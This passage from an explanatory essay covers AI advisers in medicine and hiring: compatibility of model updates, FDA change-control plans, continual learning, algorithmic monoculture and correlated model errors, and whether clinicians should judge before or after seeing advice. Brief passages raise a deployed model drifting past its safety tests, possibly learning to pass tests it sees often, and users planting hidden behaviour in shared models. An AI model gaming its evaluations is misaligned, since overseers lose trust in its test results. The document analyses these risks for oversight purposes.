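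*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to this problem and tested it with an online game, also described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

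Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The true answers were random, so nobody could get better at judging the objects without Marvin. Each worker saw 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on just the small blue squares instead of all of them. For others it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously gotten right.

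Workers whose update introduced new errors did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Workers whose update only removed errors did better.

The payments help to explain the size of the problem. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update. If all the new errors fall on objects that the worker has learned to accept, the worker earns 0.2 cents per object until they learn the new pattern, and 3.4 cents afterwards. Compared with before the update, they lose 3 cents on each object while relearning and gain only 0.2 cents on each one after that, so they need 15 objects to make up the loss on one. A worker who needed ten objects to relearn would need another 150 to break even, twice as many as the game had left. If an adviser changes often enough, its users may never make up the loss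 from one update before the next arrives.

Relearning was probably easier in the game than it would be in a hospital. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and workers found out after every object whether they had been right. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no such feedback, and few of them noticed that their adviser had become useless. But a nurse may see that a patient looks ill whatever the screen shows, while the workers could not judge an object for themselves.

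### Measuring how much an update disrupts

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

In the sepsis example, version 1 is right about 80 patients and both versions are right about 65 of them, so the score is 81%. This is the lowest score possible with these two accuracies, because version 2 makes only 15 errors, all on patients version 1 got right. The score is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible value.

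Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks, which were predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The second model always had a higher AUC, but its compatibility with the first ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a logistic regression that predicted deaths. Its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, and that ranking can improve even while many patients cross the threshold for an alert. Most real updates add far less data, so they may be less disruptive.

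Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty to training for errors on cases that the old version got right:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{loss on cases the old version got right}$$

A larger λ makes the new version avoid new errors more strongly. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty raised compatibility with little loss of performance, but raising compatibility further reduced performance more. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, but this encourages it to copy the old version's mistakes.

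With a shared adviser, a good average score can hide serious disruption at one hospital. Suppose the old version was right about 8,000 of the 10,000 patients at hospitals A, B and C, and the new one gets 400 of those 8,000 wrong. The overall score is 95%. If all 400 are at C, where the old version was right about 800 patients, the score at C is only 50%. Bansal and colleagues define a narrower compatibility that covers only cases where a particular user trusts the adviser, but they accept that developers with many users may be unable to track what each user has learned.

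### Changes that nobody can explain

An adviser that is never updated avoids disrupting its users but tends to get worse as its surroundings change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the examples of a hospital replacing its record software, wealthier people moving into a district, and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends many more people to their doctors. Updating is the usual remedy, but new training data can also make a model less accurate, and even changing the order of the data can alter the result.

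In a 2023 paper, Hatherley and Sparrow distinguished two ways such an adviser can give inconsistent answers. In "diachronic evolution", an update changes its answer to the same case. In "synchronic variation", copies at two sites give different answers at the same time because each has learned separately.

If all three hospitals use an identical shared model, their advice varies only over time. C can improve the advice for its patients by training its own final layer, but the advice then varies between sites as well. A nurse who works shifts at both A and C has to learn when to trust each of two advisers that look the same on screen.

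Users could cope with such changes more easily if someone could explain them. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why the new version gives a different answer from the old one to the same inputs. This is a narrower problem than a model being a black box. For example, an AI adviser might recommend surgery one month and, after an update, recommend drugs the next month for a patient with the same symptoms and history. An explanation of the second recommendation would not tell the doctor whether the update had corrected a mistake or introduced one. Hatherley worries that tired users will assume the newest version is right. In a federation, even the developers may struggle to investigate, because they cannot look through the records that led to the change.

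Human advisers also change their minds, and medical authorities regularly revise their guidelines without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley agrees that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur, and cites doctors' confusion early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the advice on protective equipment kept changing. But we can ask a colleague what changed, a little new information rarely changes their judgement much, and one person's change of mind affects fewer patients than an AI update does. Being able to ask is probably the most important of these differences. Language models can also answer questions about their advice, but their answers may not describe what an update actually changed.

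### Helping users keep up

One proposal is to explain the difference between versions directly. Hatherley calls this a bi-factual explanation because it compares two actual outcomes, such as the old version giving one patient a certain diagnosis and the new version giving a similar patient a different one. Most existing tools explain only one version at a time. Hatherley thinks bi-factual explanations would inherit the faults of these tools, which approximate a model's reasoning and can make a bad answer look convincing. One study found that the tools could produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. More explanations also give busy users more to read.

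Developers could instead issue an "update card" with each version, listing changes in the model's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. Hatherley objects that developers often neglect such documents, that nobody could maintain them for a model that changes every other day, and that they describe the model in general without showing how its reasoning changed.

This last objection is too demanding, because a card can help prevent harm even if the update stays opaque. In the sepsis example, a warning that version 2 misjudges very old patients would be enough to send the nurse back to those patients' bedsides, even if the card didn't explain why. This would work only if the developers had tested version 2 on that group and the nurse had read the card.

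Compatible updates leave users with less to relearn. But Hatherley points out that a high compatibility score can limit how much an update improves the adviser, a limit that matters most when conditions have changed a lot. Computing the score also requires knowing which answers were right, and doctors have no universally accepted definition of sepsis or test for it.

Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, simpler models that people can understand may often be the best choice for important decisions. If the sepsis adviser were a logistic regression, its developers could report that the weight for low blood pressure had fallen from 0.62 to 0.11, and anyone could work out which estimates would change. They still might not know why the hospitals' records had changed the weight. A simple model may also be less accurate for some tasks, though Hatherley argues that the accuracy of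 the person and the adviser together is what matters.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating this review would be slow for software retrained every few months. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another review.

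The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The December 2024 version, which the current text replaced in August 2025, explained that the methods should include preset criteria that each change must meet. The FDA Law Blog (2025) noted that a plan under that earlier version should contain only a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test.

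For the sepsis adviser, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model twice a year on new records with the same inputs. The new version might have to detect at least 85% of sepsis cases at every hospital, in records not used for training. If it missed that target at hospital C, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Adding dialysis as an input would need a new review unless the plan already described that change.

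Plans can allow a device to differ between hospitals. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 text covers both updates to every device and adaptations to a particular site or patient. Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should say which kind they intend. Hospital C could therefore have its own final layer, provided the plan specified how the manufacturer would train and test it.

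The guidance also covers updates that software makes automatically, which the 2024 version calls "continuous learning", but each change still has to follow the plan, including its tests. That would be hard for an adviser that changed after every accepted or dismissed alert, and much easier for one that collected responses for six months and then tested a new version. Even then, the tests could be misleading if the old version's advice had influenced the records they used.

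The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can break the law. The 2024 version also recommends that manufacturers warn users on the label that updates may change how the device performs, and inform them of each change, for example through a version history. This gives hospitals notice of an update but does not let them refuse it. A plan's criteria also do not have to limit new errors on cases where users already trust the device, though a manufacturer could add such a limit.

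The rules are still developing. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on, among other things, how to monitor them after release. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. An international group of regulators has issued guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The guidance aims to make national rules more alike.

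### General-purpose assistants

Doctors also take advice from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers have mostly kept these models' weights fixed after release. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Another is that users could corrupt the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it racism, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

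An assistant can still adapt without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptation within a conversation, storage of information between conversations, and changes to the weights. It describes the first two as widely used and the third as still under research. If a stored note leads to bad advice, the user can delete the note. But *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) emphasises that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights.

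*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Cursor came closer with a narrower product, updating its Tab model, which helps programmers write code, several times a day. Early in 2026, the publication Transformer reported that a researcher at Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning that year. It also described two Google designs. Titans attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights while the main model stays frozen. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the other, Nested Learning, probably just made models "forget a little bit less".

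By mid-2026, companies' assistants still did not normally learn from use. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, written after Anthropic publicly released a Mythos model in June, discusses such learning as something still to come.

Once models learn from use, much will depend on whose use changes whose model. A company could update a separate copy for each customer. Corrections from doctors at hospital C would then affect only C's copy, and the advice would vary between sites. Or the company could share learning on a very large scale by merging what all the copies had learned into one model, so that corrections at C also changed the advice at hospital A. Patel expects merging to be technically harder but solvable, and asks how a company would stop a malicious user from planting hidden behaviour in everyone's model.

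Separate copies can be expensive because computers run a large model efficiently only when they answer many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to reach full efficiency, and that someone running a personal copy alone might use computing power over 100 times less efficiently. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small set of weights for each customer. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but could not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

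Learning from use would also undermine the tests that companies and governments run before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, often with good reason. If the assistant learns to satisfy them, it will gradually refuse less, and after six months the original test results will no longer apply to the model in use. A medical assistant could similarly learn to drop warnings about drug interactions because busy doctors dismiss them.

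Training can also have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that started to bring up goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. This change came from deliberate training, not from everyday use, so it shows only that such side effects are possible.

Tests before release could still be useful, because a model that learned slowly might stay close to the tested version for months. But nobody can say in advance how long a test would remain valid. Patel suggests inspecting companies monthly or quarterly instead of concentrating on release. Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to simulate long periods of use before release and predict how the model's behaviour will change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what the model learns and retesting it once it drifts past a set limit, but warns that a model might learn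 from frequent tests how to pass them.

Any limit on drift would also have to protect small groups. Suppose the three hospitals allowed an assistant to change its advice for up to 2% of their 10,000 patients before requiring a new test. Those 200 patients could include every patient with low blood pressure at hospital C.

### What a hospital can do about a new version

A hospital can test a new version without waiting for regulators. It can run the new version in the background on its own patients, without showing staff the results, and have clinicians review the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This takes staff time, delays any improvement, and is a weak test at a small hospital. Suppose the old version catches all 50 of C's sepsis patients in a year, and the new one would miss a tenth of them. C sees about four such patients a month, so a one-month trial has only about a one-in-three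 chance of including at least one patient the new version would miss.

C could test the new version on more cases by using stored records, but only those that were not used to train it. C would therefore have to keep some of its 1,000 records out of training, which would reduce its already small influence on the shared model.

C could also keep the old version as long as it works well. This spares the staff from relearning, but the advice will slowly become outdated, and someone has to maintain software that the other hospitals no longer use. A small sepsis model costs little to run, but a hospital that is the last customer on an old version of a large assistant could lose most of the savings from sharing computers with others.

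Rolling back means returning to the old version after a new one has caused trouble. The hospital must have saved the old version, and by then some patients may already have received bad advice. Rolling back late can also do more harm than the update did. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the nurse has learned to examine the 15 very old patients and to trust version 2 on dialysis patients, so all 100 decisions are right again. If the hospital then goes back to version 1, the nurse follows its wrong advice for all 20 dialysis patients, and only 80 decisions are right, compared with 85 just after the update. A hospital should therefore roll back quickly, before staff adapt, or treat the return as another update and warn everyone about it.

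Finally, a hospital can decline an update. It then avoids new errors but also misses corrections, and it will probably face a larger change when it eventually updates. The supplier may also discourage refusal. Patel predicts that AI companies will offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and may keep their best models from those who refuse. Hospitals can partly protect themselves by negotiating before they buy. For instance, a contract could guarantee notice of each update, six months to test it, and continued support for the previous version. The supplier would have to maintain two versions at once, and would presumably charge for it.

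## When many decision-makers get the same advice

When hospitals A, B and C install the same version of an adviser, their staff tend to make the same mistakes about the same kinds of patients. A group of decision-makers can then become less accurate even though the adviser has made each member more accurate.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose five doctors each judge whether a patient has sepsis. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one doctor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong only when at least three misjudge the same patient, so it is right 94.2% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

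If all five doctors always follow the same adviser, which is right 85% of the time, each one becomes more accurate. But they never disagree, so the majority is also right 85% of the time.

Suppose instead that each doctor follows the adviser half the time, at random, and that its errors are unrelated to theirs. When the adviser is right, each doctor is right 90% of the time and the majority is right 99.1% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, each doctor is right 40% of the time and the majority is right 31.7% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 89.0% of the time.

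| | Doctors judge alone | Follow the adviser half the time | Always follow the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doctor is right | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| The majority of five is right | 94.2% | 89.0% | 85% |
| Two given doctors are both wrong | 4% | 6.3% | 15% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 1.2% | 15% |

The group loses accuracy because it counts one opinion several times. If the doctors judged alone and used the adviser only to settle three-to-two splits, the group would be right 95.5% of the time.

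The same thing happens when people average numerical estimates. If *n* people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as good as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of people would be worth only two.

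### Where group accuracy matters

Most decisions on a ward don't involve a vote. If the five doctors each see different patients, 1,000 in all, always following the adviser prevents 50 wrong decisions, and it does no harm that the doctors would have agreed with one another.

The drawback of shared advice appears when a second person is supposed to catch the first one's mistake. Suppose all 1,000 patients get a second opinion. Without the adviser, 200 get a wrong first opinion, and the second doctor is right about 160 of them. If both doctors always follow the adviser, only 150 get a wrong first opinion, but the second doctor repeats all of those errors. The number of patients with two wrong opinions rises from 40 to 150.

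Peer review has the same weakness if the reviewer consults the adviser that misled the doctor. Repeated attempts to get help have it too, since a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed at C may go to A the next day and get the same low risk estimate. A hospital that measures only how often each clinician is right will record an improvement and miss these losses.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

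When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting only one crop. The usual worry is that one unexpected shock could make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can reduce the quality of decisions even without a shock.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

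Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, while the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the average hire is worth:

| What the firms use | Average value of a hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 62.1 each |
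| One switches to the algorithm | 63.8 for that firm, 61.4 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 each |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither did.

When the firms share a list, the one that hires second gets the list's second choice. If it used its own ranking, its first choice might be a different candidate who is still available, and first choices are better on average than second choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that, for the same reason, a committee hiring two people may do better to hire one, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. A firm that switches to the algorithm gives up some of this benefit in return for accuracy. It also leaves its rival worse off by taking the best candidate more often.

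Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy. The proof assumes that the firms value candidates identically and make independent errors in their own rankings, and that candidates accept every offer. The algorithm must also be only slightly better than the firms. In the example, both firms lose by adopting it only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both gain.

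Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) prove a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. With any number of firms and sources of advice, if each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best possible total. The authors describe this as reassuring, although losing half would be terrible. The guarantee requires every source to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. It weakens if the advice systematically undervalues some good candidates, and without any condition of this kind, the loss has no limit.

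Part of this argument doesn't apply to diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis at one hospital doesn't make another hospital's diagnoses worse. But an independent judgement is valuable in both settings, and a second doctor who uses the same adviser cannot provide one.

### One vendor, many employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications by over 3 million people to 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The vendor's models recommended 58% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

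Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, though only 522 people applied for that many.

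The employers mostly used different models. The vendor usually trained a model on the game results of an employer's own staff, and only 42 models served more than one employer. But most of the games were the same for every position, and an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect every application they made during that time.

It is harder to say how many of these rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. Careful recruiters working separately would also reject someone unsuited to all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and found that rejections closely matched the independent baseline. But those researchers had designed the applicants to be similarly appealing, so employers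 had less reason to agree about them. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence that the shared vendor caused the agreement than it first appears. Sarah Bana, who worked on the study with Bommasani, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that their study contains no causal evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant seeking a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

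Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the screening and see how they do. This group would work like a holdout set and provide the missing evidence about quality.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Using several suppliers may restore less independence than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, covering 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

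Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that there may be an innocent explanation, since some wrong answers are nearly right and good models tend to choose them. The models are now old, but nothing in the pattern suggests that better models will make more independent errors.

Spiro found something similar in forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro puts it at 1.3, which is what an unlimited number of them would be worth.)

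Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, which partly explains these correlations. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no bias. The models probably share biases, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, but the 0.77 correlation overstates how much of their error comes from shared misjudgement.

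Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no further than their movement towards the truth would explain. The crowd was more accurate than any of the three models.

This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only a few months. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may be less inclined than most people to copy a model.

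Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to be wrong on the same topics as the models, though Spiro could compare only five. If models learn people's biases from what people write, someone who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats their own mistake.

### What applies to a federated adviser

None of these studies examined federated training. The employers shared a vendor, while Kim et al. and Spiro compared models that different companies had built. We therefore can't use their percentages to estimate how often hospitals A, B and C will make the same mistakes.

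The calculations about shared errors apply here, and hospitals that run an identical model share more than the organisations in most of these studies do. The three hospitals can still make different decisions if their staff override the advice, or if they measure patients differently or set different thresholds.

Training a final layer at each hospital would also restore some variety. The hiring data give a rough idea of how much, because the vendor's models were built in a similar way, with shared measurements and usually a separate model for each employer. The models differed enough that no applicant in the simulation was rejected by all of them, but real applicants were still rejected repeatedly more often than would happen by chance.

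A federation would struggle to check whether several hospitals had missed the same patients. Bommasani and colleagues could follow one person across employers because the vendor held all the records. In a federation, someone would have to link records across hospitals, and federated learning appeals to hospitals partly because it avoids doing that.

### The case for sharing anyway

A shared adviser may be accurate enough to make up for the lost variety. In the example of the five doctors, the group would do better by always following the adviser if it were right more than 94.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms ranked real résumés with language models. Among the markets that used such models, firms hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired best when each used one of the newest models, even though these made more similar errors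 than models chosen at random.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, arguing that monoculture is less harmful than its critics believe, even though Raghavan helped to prove the 2021 result. One of their arguments is that people don't err independently either. For instance, recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates.

Doctors also share training and blind spots. Suppose one patient in ten has misleading symptoms, and each doctor is right about only 20% of these patients but 80% of patients overall. The majority of five doctors is then right 88.8% of the time instead of 94.2%. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would be more accurate than this group, so a hospital should compare the adviser with the doctors it actually has.

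Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture needn't leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however employers choose. This argument works well for hiring but poorly for sepsis, because giving one patient antibiotics doesn't usually mean withholding them from another. When every hospital misses sepsis in the same patient, nobody else benefits. Intensive-care beds are more like jobs. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

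Their most constructive suggestion is to combine many separate assessments into one shared assessment. In their simulations, firms that all used the average of their separate estimates hired best, followed by firms that each used their own estimate, and then firms that shared a single ordinary estimate. Federated learning pools what hospitals have learned from past patients, whereas the simulated firms pooled separate assessments of the candidates they were considering. Training at A and B therefore does not provide a second assessment of the patient in C.

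Hedden and Raghavan take one worry about monoculture more seriously than the others, and it is the one closest to shared learning. Suppose hospitals must choose between two treatments, and each patient gets the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment does badly at first by chance, doctors stop using it and never collect the results that would show it is better. Hospitals that share all their results abandon it together. If they learn separately, one of them may keep using it, and a later comparison of everyone's records can reveal that it was better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

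A little independence can prevent this failure. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that shared learning can still succeed if some people don't strictly follow the recommendations. Nurses who sometimes reject the advice may therefore help the whole federation, provided their hospitals record the outcomes.

### What agreement is worth

People also learn from one another's decisions, and this can lead to herding, in which each person sensibly follows those before them and nobody adds new information. Shared advice can start a herd quickly, because several people act alike from the beginning. But an observer who knows that they all used the same source can discount their agreement.

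Suppose a dialysis patient at hospital C is as likely as not to have sepsis before anyone gives an opinion. A nurse who judges sepsis correctly in 80% of dialysis patients thinks this patient doesn't have it, but two colleagues have already said the patient does. If both colleagues examined the patient and are as accurate as the nurse, the odds are 4 to 1 that they are right. But if both simply repeated the adviser, which is right for 60% of these patients, they count as one weak opinion, and the odds are 8 to 3 that the nurse is right.

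People don't reliably make this correction. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants who consulted a panel of AI advisers relied on it more when its members agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but disagreement within the panel did not necessarily make decisions more accurate.

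Sasahara and colleagues also show how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of cases. Five independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time would all agree on only about a third of their patients, but when they did, they would be right 99.9% of the time. If all five always followed the 85% adviser instead, they would agree on every patient and be right 85% of the time.

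A hospital could treat unusually frequent agreement as a warning that doctors are relying on the same advice, but not as proof, because doctors also agree about easy cases. For a single patient, a nurse needs to know whether each colleague examined the patient or read the estimate off the screen.

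## Ways of giving advice that leave the judgement with the user

A hospital can ask for a nurse's opinion before showing the adviser's estimate, to ensure that the opinion is the nurse's own. It can also show the estimate first, as usual, and add warnings or explanations in the hope that the nurse will spot bad advice. More radical designs combine separate judgements by a fixed rule, or let users choose the adviser's goal. These designs differ a lot in how much effort they require from a busy user and in how well they have been tested.

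### Judging before or after the advice

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. They see its estimate first and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately when they give their own rating before seeing an AI's. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave its own rating, which contradicted the evidence in the last case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating.

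The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34% at the same step. Of the 74 people in this group, 32 ended up right, 32 settled on "medium" and only 10 agreed with the AI. The wrong advice mostly made people doubt what they had known, so a hospital that counted only accepted false alerts would miss much of the harm.

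A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had a similar result. The participants were lay people judging invented trials, but the heart-sound experiment with doctors and medical students also found no overall benefit from judging first. However, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes an experiment that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people trusted and liked them less.

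For doctors, the best comparison of the two orders, AI first or doctor first, is a 2026 paper by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The others wrote their answers, pasted them into the AI with the case, and then revised them. In both groups, the AI could produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

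Doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when it gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders could easily have been due to chance. However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

This doesn't settle which order is safer. The AI scored 87% alone, and nobody planted errors in its advice, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors used good advice. Agudo and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong. A hospital needs both findings, because doctors don't know in advance whether the advice will be right.

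The trial also found that seeing the doctor's answers influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first, compared with 3% when it had not. This happened despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. A simple remedy is to give the AI the case without the doctor's answers and compare its list with the doctor's afterwards.

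### Two uses for a first judgement

There are good reasons to record what users think before they see the advice, even if judging first does little to improve the final decision. One is that users work through the case before the advice can influence them. A nurse who has written "low blood pressure, probably from dialysis" has a specific reason to weigh against the alert.

The other reason, as the eardrum experiment suggested, is that a shared model learning from users' decisions needs examples, or labels, that its own advice has not influenced. When Agudo and colleagues made the AI contradict the evidence in one case, 66% of the judge-first group's first judgements would have corrected its error, but only 43% of their final judgements would have.

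Everett and colleagues similarly used what the second-opinion doctors had written before seeing the AI to measure their unaided performance, so they did not need a separate group without AI.

For both purposes, the software has to save the user's first judgement before it shows any advice, and keep it separate from the final decision. In a federation, every site would have to do this the same way. Otherwise the shared model would learn from judgements made before seeing advice at hospital A and judgements influenced by advice at hospital C, and no one could tell them apart.

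The main drawback is the added time. Doctors in the trial took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second. The difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half is tolerable in a ten-minute case but not in a ninety-second one. Asking the nurse to judge first for only a random tenth of patients would limit the added time, but it would protect the nurse's reasoning only for those patients.

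### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning requires much less of the user. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) published *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. In their earlier trial in Pakistan, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The new participants had also been trained, for at least ten hours according to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

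Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also got two nudges, small changes in presentation that steer people without restricting them. One was a note giving ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other was a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, which the researchers obtained by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

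Physicians who got the nudges scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the drop that errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are only roughly comparable. Because the physicians got both nudges together, we can't tell from the trial which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it distinguished good recommendations from bad ones, while the note was the same for all six. A note about high overall accuracy could even make scores worse if it leads users to doubt themselves, as may have happened in the heart-sound experiment.

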